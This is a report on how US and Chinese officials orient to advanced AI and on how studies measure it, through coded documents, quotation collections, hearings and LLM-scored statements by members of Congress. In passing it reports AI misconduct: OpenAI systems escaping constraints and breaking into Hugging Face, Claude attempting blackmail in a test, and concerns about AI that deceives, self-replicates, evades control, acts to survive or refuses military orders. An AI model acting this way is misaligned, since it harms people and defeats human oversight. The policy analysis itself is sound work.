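# How US and Chinese decision makers orient to advanced AI: the evidence and how to measure it

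## Who decides on AI in the two countries, and what it means to orient to it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means today's most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers hope to build next. Companies in the United States and China make most of these systems. Officials in both governments have to decide what to fund, what to restrict, what to buy for their armed forces and what to raise with the other country. They disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI is, even within the same government. One official may treat it as a source of growth, while a colleague sees a technology that could escape human control. A decision maker's orientation is the set of aspects of advanced AI that they attend to, believe in, worry about, rank first and act on.

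Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains.

### Why perceptions matter apart from the facts

The case for studying what officials think, and not only what the technology can do, draws heavily on the political scientist Robert Jervis. A government choosing a policy has to predict what other governments will do, based on an image of them that may be wrong. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision makers fit incoming information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. On this account, the risk of misperception is close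 to its highest with advanced AI, because nobody can yet inspect an AGI and much of what a rival does happens inside company data centres or classified programmes.

Jervis did not conclude that such people are irrational. He noted that in the 1930s Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his own hypothesis, just as Chamberlain did. Churchill was right, but not because he was more open-minded about the evidence. So researchers have to establish what an official thinks about AI separately from whether that view is correct.

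Misreading a rival or an ally can do concrete harm. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83), Jervis gave the example of Theodore Roosevelt's quarrel with Japan in 1907–08. Roosevelt described the situation as tense, expecting Britain to restrain Japan. The British thought the United States was the one that needed a warning, and became less willing to help. Jervis wrote that statesmen too often assume their counterparts see the world as they do.

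The same mistake is easy to make about AI. In the February newsletter *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, warned of a tendency in Washington to project its own attitudes onto Beijing and assume that if America is racing to AGI, China must be too. He also reported that fear of China getting to AGI first became a key rationale for US export controls on advanced chips. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads the Biden-era controls as an effort to control the critical nodes that frontier AI in China depends on. The two accounts are compatible, but an official in Beijing who does not expect AGI soon has little reason to believe that this fear motivated the controls, and will probably see them only as containment.

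### The six concerns

Six concerns cover most of what officials in either country say they want from AI or fear about it.

1. Economic benefit means growth, productivity and new industries. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis of the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, traces it partly to a worry about scarcity: Beijing will have fewer resources in the coming decades and urgently needs efficiency.
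2. Military advantage means better weapons, intelligence and command, or denying them to an enemy. Two scholars at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, put a surprise attack with AGI among the first things to guard against. Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, made the argument in the army's official newspaper.
3. Geopolitical risk is the danger of losing ground to a rival power, or of rivalry itself getting out of hand. "The risk of not being first is high," said Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, in remarks that The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) carried on October 4.
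4. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend. Officials usually speak of "loss of control", meaning AI acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. Rong and Hu asked whether humans could truly control a powerful AGI at all.
5. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. President Trump has acknowledged the problem of bad actors misusing AI, while arguing that federal law enforcement can deal with them.
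6. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. The official worry comes second-hand. Chan counted the idea of self-improving AI among the drivers of American policy, and described "key officials" under Biden who feared that China reaching AGI first would upend the balance of power.

In July 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This counts as misalignment because nobody directed the attack. If a criminal gang had used the same systems to attack Hugging Face, it would have been misuse. The distinction matters for policy because prosecutors can charge a gang, so Trump's answer about law enforcement addresses misuse (the fifth concern) but mostly leaves out misalignment (the fourth).

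### Five things that "orientation" can mean

People who ask what a government "thinks about AI" tend to treat five questions as one: how much attention an official gives a concern in speeches, reading and meetings; what she believes is true or likely; what worries her; which concern she ranks first when two conflict; and what she does with money, rules and orders.

A hypothetical deputy minister, in either Washington or Beijing, thinks AI systems will more likely than not escape human control within fifteen years, and this frightens her. She has never said so in public, because her superiors would take it as doubt about their policy. If slowing down meant falling behind the rival country, she would keep going, since she thinks only the leader will get to write the safety rules. Last spring she approved a large subsidy for chip factories.

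Different methods can give different pictures of the same official. A word count of her speeches would find no mention of loss of control, an anonymous survey would place her among the most alarmed people in her government, and an audit of her budget would show spending directed at growth and rivalry. Each result would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to report any one of them as her overall view of AI.

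The deputy minister is invented, but the same gaps appear in real cases. Jervis remarked that the demands of leadership may lead decision makers to voice fewer doubts than they have. He also thought that scholars who quantified the diplomatic documents of 1914 had failed to measure perceptions accurately, and counting words about AI may have the same problem. On ranking, Clayton's argument resembles the deputy minister's. He said that being first would better enable the United States to address the risks. Someone could hold that position whether they take the risks lightly or very seriously, so we cannot tell from this statement alone how seriously he takes them.

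Actions are harder to fake than words, and Chan gives them more weight, but the same action can be consistent with different beliefs. In early 2025, the China newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. The believer cites the $47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund as a sign of AGI ambitions. The sceptic replies that narrower economic or military aims would justify the same spending. The sceptic seems right, because spending on chips serves at least four of the six concerns. It shows that someone ranks chips highly but is little evidence of why.

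### Who decides, and how openly they speak

Views on AI belong to particular people and offices, not to "the United States" or "China" as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* recommends that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI specify what they mean by "AGI" and who they mean by "China." The question of who is meant applies equally to Washington.

In the United States, the White House sets AI policy. On October 4, 2026, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other named members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces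 "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend improvements under existing authorities. It is therefore a coordinating body so far, without new regulatory powers.

Congress controls federal spending and could legislate, but as of early October 2026 it had passed no law broadly regulating AI. The Department of War, formerly Defense, buys military systems. Commerce administers export controls on chips, and Treasury reviews investments, including American investments in Chinese AI firms. The intelligence agencies assess what China is doing, and with Clayton's appointment their chief also coordinates AI policy.

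Much of US policymaking on AI happens in public. Clayton rejected a pause in AI development on television in September, while David Sacks, his predecessor as the White House's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science council, has backed the idea of a slowdown. Congress questions witnesses in public hearings. At one on April 16, Chan (2026) told the House committee on competition with China that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Commerce and Treasury make their positions known mainly through published rules. The Department of War publishes strategies and budgets but classifies many details, and the intelligence agencies release a small part of what they write.

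The Politburo is at the top of China's system. It had 24 members in 2023, drawn from the Party, the state and the PLA. Party commissions sit close to it, including the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang led in early 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans, including the 2017 plan to make China the leading AI power by 2030. Ministries, above all the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, turn these plans into programmes, and city governments do much of the practical work. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide's 2023 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Beijing's municipal government arranged subsidised computing power for model developers within weeks of a Politburo signal.

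The Cyberspace Administration decides which chatbots reach the public. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE model in March 2023 and then waited months for the agency's rules and a licence. The PLA has its own chain of command under the Central Military Commission.

The Chinese leadership speaks less often and with more care. The Politburo's views reach outsiders mostly through short official summaries of its meetings. Some of these meetings are study sessions, at which experts lecture the leaders. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of one such summary quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says the sessions also serve as signals to lower officials. Because the summaries are written partly as signals, an omission is weak evidence that the leaders overlooked a topic. After the session on AI of April 25, 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out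 in DigiChina's *Forum* that the published account mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. It did not mention large language models or generative AI either, but the leaders had certainly noticed them, since Xi Jinping had met the founder of DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer of such models, only weeks before.

Ministries and the Cyberspace Administration publish plans and rules but rarely debate them in public. PLA writers can be surprisingly direct, as Rong and Hu were, although editors review the army newspaper for alignment with Party positions. Scientists at state-linked institutes talk the most. Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Lab, once briefed Xi on AI. Song-Chun Zhu runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national political advisory body. In an interview that Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduced, Zhu dismissed most company talk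 of AGI as fundraising. Statements by such scientists show which ideas could reach the leadership, but not whether the leaders accept them.

Geopolitechs observes that the imbalance leaves an "information vacuum", which Americans fill with guesses, including that there is a hidden Manhattan Project. A central word in the Chinese documents is vague, which makes guessing easier.

### The trouble with 通用人工智能

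The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) puts *tongyong*, "general" or "general-purpose", before the ordinary words for artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* describes the AI, whereas the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" describes the intelligence, which invites comparison with a human mind. The Chinese term can therefore mean either a machine that equals a person or just a system that handles many tasks instead of one.

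The choice of translation affects how one reads the highest-level texts. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing risks. Jiang and Feng's *South China Morning Post* report, *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, translated the term as "AGI". Heide chose "general artificial intelligence" and noted that both other translations are also used.

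William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the concern over terminology is misplaced. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they called the English concept "broadly understood" and said the AI researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term as a name for the same thing. Their team had gone through thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries are talking about the same endgame. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* likewise interprets the term in 2025 policy documents as AGI.

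CSET's own translator is among those on the other side. In a note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2025 interview with Zhu, the translator prefers "general purpose AI", arguing that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. The translator cites earlier work by Hannas and Chang, which only partly fits their later position. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of documents and took the term to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level, match it or exceed it. They preferred "general AI" and thought "AGI" was no longer useful. Writers can use two terms interchangeably without making clear how capable a system they have in mind.

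Both camps especially want to claim support from a *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo meeting. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites it as proof of the modest reading, because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI that does one job. The passage Chan quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as generalising "in a human-like way". That describes something more capable than a chatbot with several functions, but much less capable than a machine that transforms the world. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 provides even less evidence, with a single clause about exploring development paths for the technology. Commenters on a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* soon argued over the same translation.

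The modest reading is the safer default for policy documents, but not for every Chinese text, because some writers make their meaning clear. Rong and Hu wrote out the Chinese term once and then used the English acronym "AGI" throughout, and their editor glossed it as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has defined AGI in a speech as human-level general cognitive ability. When a writer defines the term or uses the English acronym, readers can rely on that. Without either, the Chinese term is ambiguous, and a translator who picks one English equivalent is making a judgement that readers of the English cannot see.

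English now has a similar problem. Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", so a White House statement from October 2026 about leading the world in super intelligence may not refer to machines smarter than people.

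## Coded comparisons of policy documents

Document coding applies written rules to many passages so that other people can check the judgements, whereas a translator choosing between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" judges one passage at a time. Researchers choose a set of documents, called the corpus, and write a codebook that defines each category. Coders then tag every passage that fits a category, and the researchers can compare the tagged US and Chinese passages.

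The codebook's categories and the choice of documents both limit the results of a coded comparison. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, for example, AI providers should be careful with any model that has the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". If the codebook covers only privacy, bias and transparency, coders can't record that sentence, and the comparison will make it look as if nobody in China wrote about loss of control. Similarly, researchers who leave out military documents will find few military aims.

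### The AGORA codebook

CSET and Purdue University built AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a database of AI laws, regulations and standards. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes its codebook, which has 77 codes in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the sectors where people use AI, including defence. One annotator codes each document and another reviews the result.

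AGORA's annotators consider only the operative text, meaning the parts that require, fund or forbid something. In a US bill, this leaves out the "findings of Congress", where the sponsors usually explain why they want the law. AGORA is therefore better evidence of what legislators want done about AI than of what they believe about it.

Coverage also leans heavily towards the United States. Of the first 168 documents the team fully coded, 140 were American federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the archive, warns users in its *Documentation* not to draw broad conclusions about China from the relatively few Chinese documents in the archive. Anyone comparing the two countries therefore has to build a new corpus.

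### Siddiqui and colleagues' 44 documents

In April 2024, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues coded and compared 44 documents on AI, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find subjects that officials from the two countries could usefully discuss (*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original. The government texts came from a policy database and from a report on AI safety in China by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and the team added white papers and technical reports from AI companies. They chose national documents, mostly from 2023 or later, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each side addresses its own people.

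Their approach built on *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which drew 314 types of risk from company policies and from European, American and Chinese rules. Their codebook used AGORA's risk factors and governance strategies and added a risk category, "dangerous capabilities", for threats on the scale of national security. They tagged passages instead of whole documents, which gave them 430 quotes, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

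Two of the authors then separately graded how far the countries overlapped on each category and settled disagreements by discussion. The grades have the following meanings:

- Strong: most or all of the material shows the same understanding in both countries.
- Moderate: the understandings overlap, but with key differences.
- Weak: most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

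The authors graded overlap on risks as strong for limited transparency to users and poor reliability, and as weak only for privacy. They graded it as moderate for robustness, bias, interpretability, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. They do not explain the privacy grade, because they discuss only strong and moderate overlap. They found less agreement on what to do. Overlap was strong on using AI to make AI safer and on bringing companies, experts and officials together, but weak on liability, disclosure and controls on inputs such as chips.

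These grades measure whether the two countries mean the same thing by a term, not how much either country cares about it. Reliability earned a "strong" because the US standards agency NIST and China's industry ministry describe it in much the same way, and it would earn the same grade even if both governments gave it low priority.

The dangerous capabilities category matters most for the six concerns, and its details are more informative than its grade. The authors saw "quite strong overlap" on chemical and biological weapons. American documents often mention the danger. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, referred to it in a 2024 standard but removed the reference from a later draft. CAICT, a state-linked Chinese research institute, tests whether models help with hazardous chemicals, but classifies this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's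 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much an AI system would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

Both TC260 and the Biden order mention cyberattacks carried out with AI. The Americans worried more about accidentally strengthening a rival's capabilities, and this fear appears in a separate order restricting investment in "countries of concern". OpenAI and other American developers list persuasion as a danger. The authors found little about it in the Chinese documents, although Chinese regulators have long had special rules for algorithms that could sway public opinion. They found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human control, but judged the issue "much more widely discussed" in the United States.

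The category graded "moderate" combines misuse, such as help with weapons, with misalignment, such as evading control. The single grade therefore hides a fairly close match on misuse involving biological or chemical weapons and a wide gap on loss of control.

### Whose views the 430 quotes represent

US executive bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American quotes (85 percent), while Chinese Party and state bodies supplied only 82 of the 241 Chinese quotes (about a third). Of the other Chinese quotes, 115 came from companies and 44 from three documents classed as "other". Companies wrote 16 of the 44 documents in the comparison, and 13 of those 16 are Chinese. Much of the comparison is therefore between the White House and firms such as Tencent and Alibaba.

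Siddiqui and colleagues include company documents because, they argue, companies help write standards, advise officials and show how rules work in practice. This is reasonable if the aim is to find topics for dialogue, but company documents are weaker evidence of what officials think. For example, Tencent's citations of American tests for dangerous capabilities show that its researchers read American reports, and reveal very little about the State Council's views.

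Policy in both countries has also changed since these documents were written. The American half of the comparison relies heavily on the Biden order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the authors note. In China, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and a September 2025 update added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. The finding that Americans discuss loss of control much more describes the first half of 2024 and can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

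It is also unclear how often another team would have assigned the same grades. Siddiqui and colleagues flagged doubtful cases and had an editor check samples, but they did not formally measure agreement between coders. Arnold and colleagues had tested AGORA and found that agreement was substantial overall but varied from code to code. That result does not apply to Siddiqui and colleagues' codebook, which has new categories and is applied to passages instead of documents. Grades near the line between strong and moderate are the most open to doubt because no numerical threshold separates the two.

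A more careful team using the same codebook would still miss three of the six concerns, because the codebook has no category for growth, military advantage or AI that speeds up AI research. It covers geopolitical risk only indirectly. A coder can tag a restriction on chip sales as an "input control", but has no tag for the fear of a rival that led to it. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the official text of the AI Plus programme, appeared after the team had finished. Its main purpose, for example, is wider use of AI across the economy, which a codebook of risks and governance methods would leave uncoded.

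### Collections of leaders' statements

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected quotations rather than coding a fixed set of documents. They first searched for *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("artificial general intelligence"), then took further keywords from the results, including the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They used a similar procedure for the United States, favouring statements by policymakers or testimony given to them. They kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they describe the method as subjective and not systematic.

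The method can show that someone close to government has voiced a concern, but not how common the concern is, because the collection could not include officials who thought the whole subject was nonsense.

Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a prominent Chinese cybersecurity scholar, warned of AI systems that harm people to protect their own "right to survive". US Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. Four senators asked committees to define AGI and assess its risks, and another group of four warned that terrorists and foreign adversaries could misuse powerful AI.

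The American and Chinese quotations on safety come from different kinds of sources. Three of the five American quotations come from members of Congress, while four of the seven Chinese ones come from scholars and the other three from a single TC260 standard. Wasil and Durgin also report concern about intelligence explosions in both countries, but the only quotation they print that uses the term is the one from Peking University. The quotations support the claim that American policymakers are concerned about loss of control and misuse, but don't show whether they are concerned about an intelligence explosion.

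Siddiqui and colleagues' corpus also includes the TC260 standard. The two studies' findings of Chinese concern about self-replicating models may rely partly on the same sentence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

A newer collection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, has a similar bias, as its title makes clear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published it in April 2026. The collection includes a call for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Readers can use it to find sources, but not to estimate how typical those sources are.

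### American states and Senate hearings

Most of these codebooks leave out benefits. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) included them in *Regulating AI*. They searched for official AI committees in all 50 American states, found them in 31, and coded the reports that 18 had published. They recorded why each state took an interest in AI, which sectors it expected to gain or suffer, and how deeply it discussed each benefit and risk. The committees called for balance, but their reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to treat risks briefly.

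A study that coded only risks would have listed the committees' worries but missed that they gave more weight to the benefits. This is a good reason to doubt any account of a government's outlook based only on a risk codebook. The finding does not apply to Washington, let alone Beijing, because the committees' job was to advise on state policy, and state governments do not run armies or control chip exports.

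At the federal level, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Its author drew the themes from the testimony instead of starting with a fixed list, so any of the six concerns could appear if a witness raised it. Witnesses do most of the talking at hearings, so the themes partly reflect who was invited. Two of Wasil and Durgin's American quotations, for example, come from testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at one of these hearings. The author set out to study industry influence and rightly tabulated who testified.

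### Topic models and machine coders

A topic model is a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates what share of each document belongs to each group. It needs no codebook and can process far more text than people can, but somebody still has to decide what each group of words means.

The results can be hard to interpret. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) models American and European documents in separate sets for industrial policy (28 documents), national security (19) and antitrust (10). The documents include executive orders, bills and sections of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the industrial policy set, two bills on the AI workforce and one on access to research computing have almost identical profiles, with 39 percent of each bill's text assigned to the same topic. Either the bills share a lot of standard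 legislative wording or the model cannot distinguish their purposes. This kind of method can detect economic aims and, less precisely, security ones. It will probably miss a single-sentence mention of an intelligence explosion in a long plan.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that an earlier topic model of Chinese, European and American policies found significant differences in priority areas. *Structural consistency in AI governance* analyses 54 Chinese central-level policies from 2016 to 2025, a much purer sample of government writing than Siddiqui and colleagues' 30 documents. But it uses frequent terms to score how well the policies fit together, so the score concerns their design. The word counts behind it could reveal attention to growth or security.

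*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps which terms occur together in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, to see how each government turns AI into a security matter. It handles the language problem carefully, using a custom dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms. In principle, the method can detect military, geopolitical and misuse concerns if officials name them. The choice of texts is a bigger worry. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is in the corpus, addresses foreign governments, whereas Biden's executive order gave instructions to American agencies, so any difference between the two could come from their audiences rather than their countries.

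Large language models can now apply a codebook. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used one to rate how fully about 1,000 AGORA documents covered the risks on its own list. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency received the most coverage. The team cautions that the model tended to count a risk as covered whenever a document contained governance language, which may partly explain why "governance failure" ranks so high. Most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The list covers harms, so it can capture concern about misuse and misalignment but not a government's desire to use AI for growth.

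The table rates whether the main codebooks and methods could detect each concern in a document that contained it. "Partly" means the concern would appear only as a sector, a policy tool or part of a broader category.

| Source | Economic benefit | Military advantage | Geopolitical risk | Misalignment | Misuse | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues (full AGORA codebook) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
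| Siddiqui and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Wasil and Durgin | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Migineishvili and colleagues | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

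## What US officials and members of Congress say in public

One researcher spent about $300 having language models rate every member of Congress on their views about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave each member three scores from 0 to 100, for how seriously they take AGI, how far they see AI as a danger to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drives their views. The researcher instructed GPT-4o to give a China score of 50 if a member cites China as one reason among several, and 100 if China is the only reason they cite.

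Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The researcher counted about 20 members as taking AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Belief in AGI showed no party split. Existential worry split by party only at the extreme, where most of the highest scorers were Democrats. The researcher thought the rest of that chart looked mostly like noise. Members of both parties brought up China, but the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

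The list includes quotations, so readers can check it. Only three of the quoted members, Democratic Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts, name AGI. A few others describe it in different words. Representative Brad Sherman, for example, expects a new species more intelligent than humans "in our lifetime". But Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said only that AI would probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which is compatible with expecting nothing beyond very good office software. Senator Mike Rounds talked about "bad guys" creating pandemics, which is misuse. The entry for Representative Dan Crenshaw has no quotation, only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

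The researcher's data file holds more quotations than the list, so the classifications may have better support than they seem to. The researcher put Burlison among the members who worry only about losing a race to China, but that still looks doubtful because Burlison showed an interest in growth at a House roundtable in April 2026. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, he marvelled at a company that had automated its factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

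The researcher spot-checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy, but nobody has compared them with a full set of human ratings. Random error tends to hide real differences between groups, so it could partly explain why the scores show no party split on AGI. The conservative tilt towards China appeared despite the noise, which makes it more believable, unless GPT-4o's scores partly reflect what it had learned about each member's party. I would use the exercise to find members and their statements, and put little weight on the numbers.

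### Hearings, a roundtable and a proposed ban

Individual remarks are easier to judge than scores because we can see what prompted them. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to set up a "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI before anyone else. In early 2025 Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios he meant contracts with AI companies, modelled on the Apollo programme.

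When the interviewer asked how the commission had dealt with the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to discuss them. His colleague Randall Schriver worried more that America might be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

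Kuiken had also told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Such caution about a secretive rival is understandable, but it makes the case for the project hard to refute, because a report that Beijing has no crash programme for AGI would not weaken it.

Some members of Congress paid more attention to loss of control at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China. But most of the discussion kept to the theme of the hearing's title, "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The blogger thezvi, who reviewed the hearing member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained of "constant invocations" of democratic AI and the need to win. Representative Ritchie Torres, for instance, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become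 the superpower of the century.

But the hearing also included exchanges that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with human laws. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Jack Clark of Anthropic offered some reassurance about safety testing, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its systems and leave the world to deal with an independent AGI.

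Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked about the strategic surprise that could follow. Officials mention this concern least. It is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, though Moran framed it as a question about national security.

The choice of witnesses explains part of this. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had testified that there were two races, the familiar one with China and another of "humanity against time". Tokuda opened her question by citing his testimony. Representative Dusty Johnson said that what members had heard that day had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them. With a different witness, perhaps neither Tokuda nor Johnson would have raised the subject. Krishnamoorthi's preparation is better evidence of a settled concern, since he was already working on a bill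 and brought a film clip about rogue AI. Tokuda asked two other questions first and left no time for an answer on superintelligence, so she either gave it third priority or mainly wanted it on the record.

Attending events on advanced AI can also be a sign that members of Congress are paying attention to it. On September 18, 2025, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, joined a forum of about 80 people in the Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion, which covered misuse, loss of control and systems that could "automate the process of automation". Many participants doubted that a Manhattan Project was the right model. The organisers' rules kept remarks anonymous, so we don't know which of these views Foster and Lieu share.

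By the roundtable of April 16, 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected customers because it appeared able to get past conventional cybersecurity. Several members openly worried about the model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before "the house is on fire".

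Other members had more ordinary complaints, such as federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. A coder would find his example hard to classify. It is both a military concern and misalignment in the plain sense, though the people who usually talk about misalignment might be relieved to see a weapon refuse an order.

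Sanders went furthest, announcing a bill on September 3, 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence and repeating his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He cited the Hugging Face break-in and argued that company leaders admit they are losing control. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cosponsored the bill, which had no published text at that point.

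The Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the outgoing Republican Congress, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. The day after the vote, Representative Yassamin Ansari posted a call for a pause, regulation and a ban on artificial superintelligence from "Day 1". MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Casar endorsed her post with a "Yes!" At the April roundtable, Ansari had talked about AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and the climate. A score based on her statements from that spring would have been out of date by November.

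Most Democratic plans are more modest. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against formal safety standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to disclose times their systems had acted in ways the designers did not intend. They were requesting data on misalignment, although they presented it as a question about security practices. Some Republicans want rules too. Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm.

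### The White House from Paris to the accord

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and pursuing growth that benefits workers. Vance compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*) and warned that too much regulation could kill it. *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) reports that he also cautioned other countries against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries".

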